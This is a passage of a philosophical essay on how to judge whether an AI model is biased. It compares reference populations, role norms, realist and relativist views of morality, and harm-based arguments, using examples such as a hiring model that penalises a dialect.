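Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that preference training already works partly in this way. Developers usually ask annotators which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they would personally enjoy. *Positive Alignment* (2026) builds on the same argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest norms for a general-purpose assistant, which should not assume it knows what a person wants, should leave hard choices to that person, and should respect other people's interests.

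The same act can be right in one role and biased in another. According to a review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023), a person who has a special duty to a particular child may put that child first, but a lifeguard who did so could be guilty of favoritism.

Traffic rules show how a norm can replace a population as the reference. Suppose drivers average 58 kilometers per hour on a road with a limit of 50. A self-driving car that keeps to 50 has a skew of −8 kilometers per hour relative to the drivers, but it is obeying the law. Similarly, someone who assesses job applications should score them on what the job requires. The hiring model violates that norm even if every recruiter in the country does too.

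Critics can object that this answer still depends on choosing a population. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate the norms, so someone has to decide who the stakeholders are. People also disagree about a chatbot's role. A friend, a counselor and a judge should respond differently to an account of a quarrel, and users may want any of the three. A written standard such as OpenAI's leaves such choices to the company.

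Part of the reply is that people can choose a rule without their own behavior being the standard. Legislators who set a speed limit may all drive too fast, but their driving doesn't change the limit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree more easily on a few rules than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, groups that disagree can each have their own. Where it affects outsiders and no agreement exists, developers could follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated.

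Gabriel describes one way to work out such a hypothetical agreement, Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their position in society. Anyone who might turn out to speak the stigmatized dialect would have a strong reason to reject a penalty for it. The method is less helpful when people disagree about what is reasonable, for example about whether a chatbot should give both sides of the death penalty debate, because whoever imagines the agreement may put their own views into it.

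He also considers building on principles that people already share, such as human rights, which religious and secular traditions support for different reasons. But people who agree on a word may disagree about what it means. He cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including fairness, but substantial differences in how they were interpreted. Companies and private industry had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

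Role norms are the most convincing basis for judging the hiring model because they explain what it does wrong without counting anyone's opinion. They are less decisive for a chatbot's politics, where people disagree about both the role and the norm.

### Whether "biased" still means anything

If critics can choose any reference population, they can make almost any model look biased or unbiased. A skeptic might conclude that the word "biased" means nothing.

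That doesn't follow for claims about skew. A girl who is 130 centimeters tall is tall for a six-year-old and short for a twelve-year-old, and both statements are true. Similarly, the model in the invented survey at the start said yes more often than US adults and less often than adults worldwide. The claim that it said yes more often than adults worldwide would be false. Once a critic has stated the reference, we can use the data to check whether the claim is true.

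This reply doesn't cover the moral use of "biased". Someone who calls the hiring model biased wants the company to change it. If the word meant only "contrary to my group's norms", the recruiters could agree and change nothing. That person and a recruiter who denies the model is biased could also both be right, each by their own group's norms. But they clearly disagree about whether the company should use the model.

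Danks and London give an example of a dispute that remains even when the standards are clear. Some people think a self-driving car should minimize deaths, whoever the victims are, while others think it may give priority to its passengers. A car that does so is biased by the first standard but not by the second. Stating both standards shows what the two sides disagree about, but the manufacturer still has to decide how the car will behave.

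### A model that shares the majority's prejudice

Whether public opinion could settle such a dispute depends on what makes a moral norm correct. A moral realist believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so public opinion is at most evidence about what is right. A relativist believes that a community's norms settle what is right in that community.

How good a majority's opinion is as evidence depends on how people reached their opinions. By a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, if 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and polling more people makes a correct majority even less likely. People who learned a prejudice from the same schools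 and newspapers also don't judge independently, so thousands of them may provide little more evidence than a few.

For a realist, then, if the majority's prejudice is wrong, both the majority and a model that matches it perfectly are biased. A model that rated Straattaal exactly as the Dutch public does could still treat its speakers unjustly. The difficulty for the realist is knowing when the majority is mistaken, since a developer can believe there is a moral truth without knowing what it is.

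A relativist must conclude that the model is unbiased if the prejudice fits the community's norms. But it may fit them less often than people's behavior suggests. Recruiters who mark applicants down for their dialect may also believe that employers should judge applicants on ability alone. If most of the community believes this, a relativist can say that the model and the recruiters both violate the community's norm.

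The harder case is a community that sincerely approves of the treatment. A majority may refuse to say that a man is never justified in beating his wife, as we saw in the conflict between matching survey answers and respecting human rights. If such answers express the community's norms, the relativist has to say that a model repeating them is unbiased there, and that a local reformer who objects is wrong until enough people agree with her. The relativist can still condemn the violence by another community's norms, but the first community has no reason to accept those norms. Most people also belong to several communities, so the relativist has to say which one counts. Speakers of a dialect, for example, may have different norms from the public around them.

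Gabriel rejects the naive relativist view that whoever governs a territory may decide how people use AI there. But he thinks the dispute between realists and relativists about value matters less to developers than it seems to, because in practice they can align a model only with people's beliefs about value. Realists and relativists may therefore run the same survey, but they would use it differently. If 70% of people in a community sincerely approved of a prejudice, the relativist would consider the question settled, while the realist would still need to ask whether their reasons were good.

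### Asking who is harmed

A critic can often make the case against a model without comparing it with people. In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many gave vague or inconsistent reasons for calling a system biased. They asked researchers to state which behavior is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

In the hiring case, the model scores the same qualifications lower when the applicant writes in the dialect, so that person doesn't get an interview. The dialect has no bearing on the job, and employers shouldn't deny people work for irrelevant reasons. This argument compares how the model treats two applicants, without using any figure for how people behave. A realist and a relativist can both accept it if they agree about fair hiring.

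Pointing to a harm is not enough to show that a ranking is biased, since every ranking disappoints someone. The argument also needs the premise that the reason for the low score is irrelevant, which is both a moral and a factual judgment. Stinson (2025), in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, argues that statistical biases can lead to morally important ones, and an account of the harm can show where that happens.

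The method can also change whom a complaint is about. A chatbot's frequent use of "delve" hardly hurts anyone by itself. The harm falls on writers whom readers or detectors mistake for machines, so their complaint is mainly against those readers and detectors. Flattery may harm someone outside the conversation, such as a user's sister who never gets an apology.

Political slant is harder to assess in this way. A voter who reads only one side's arguments may be less able to make up her own mind, which harms her even if she likes the answer. But a critic has to decide which positions deserve consideration in order to say which arguments the chatbot should have included.
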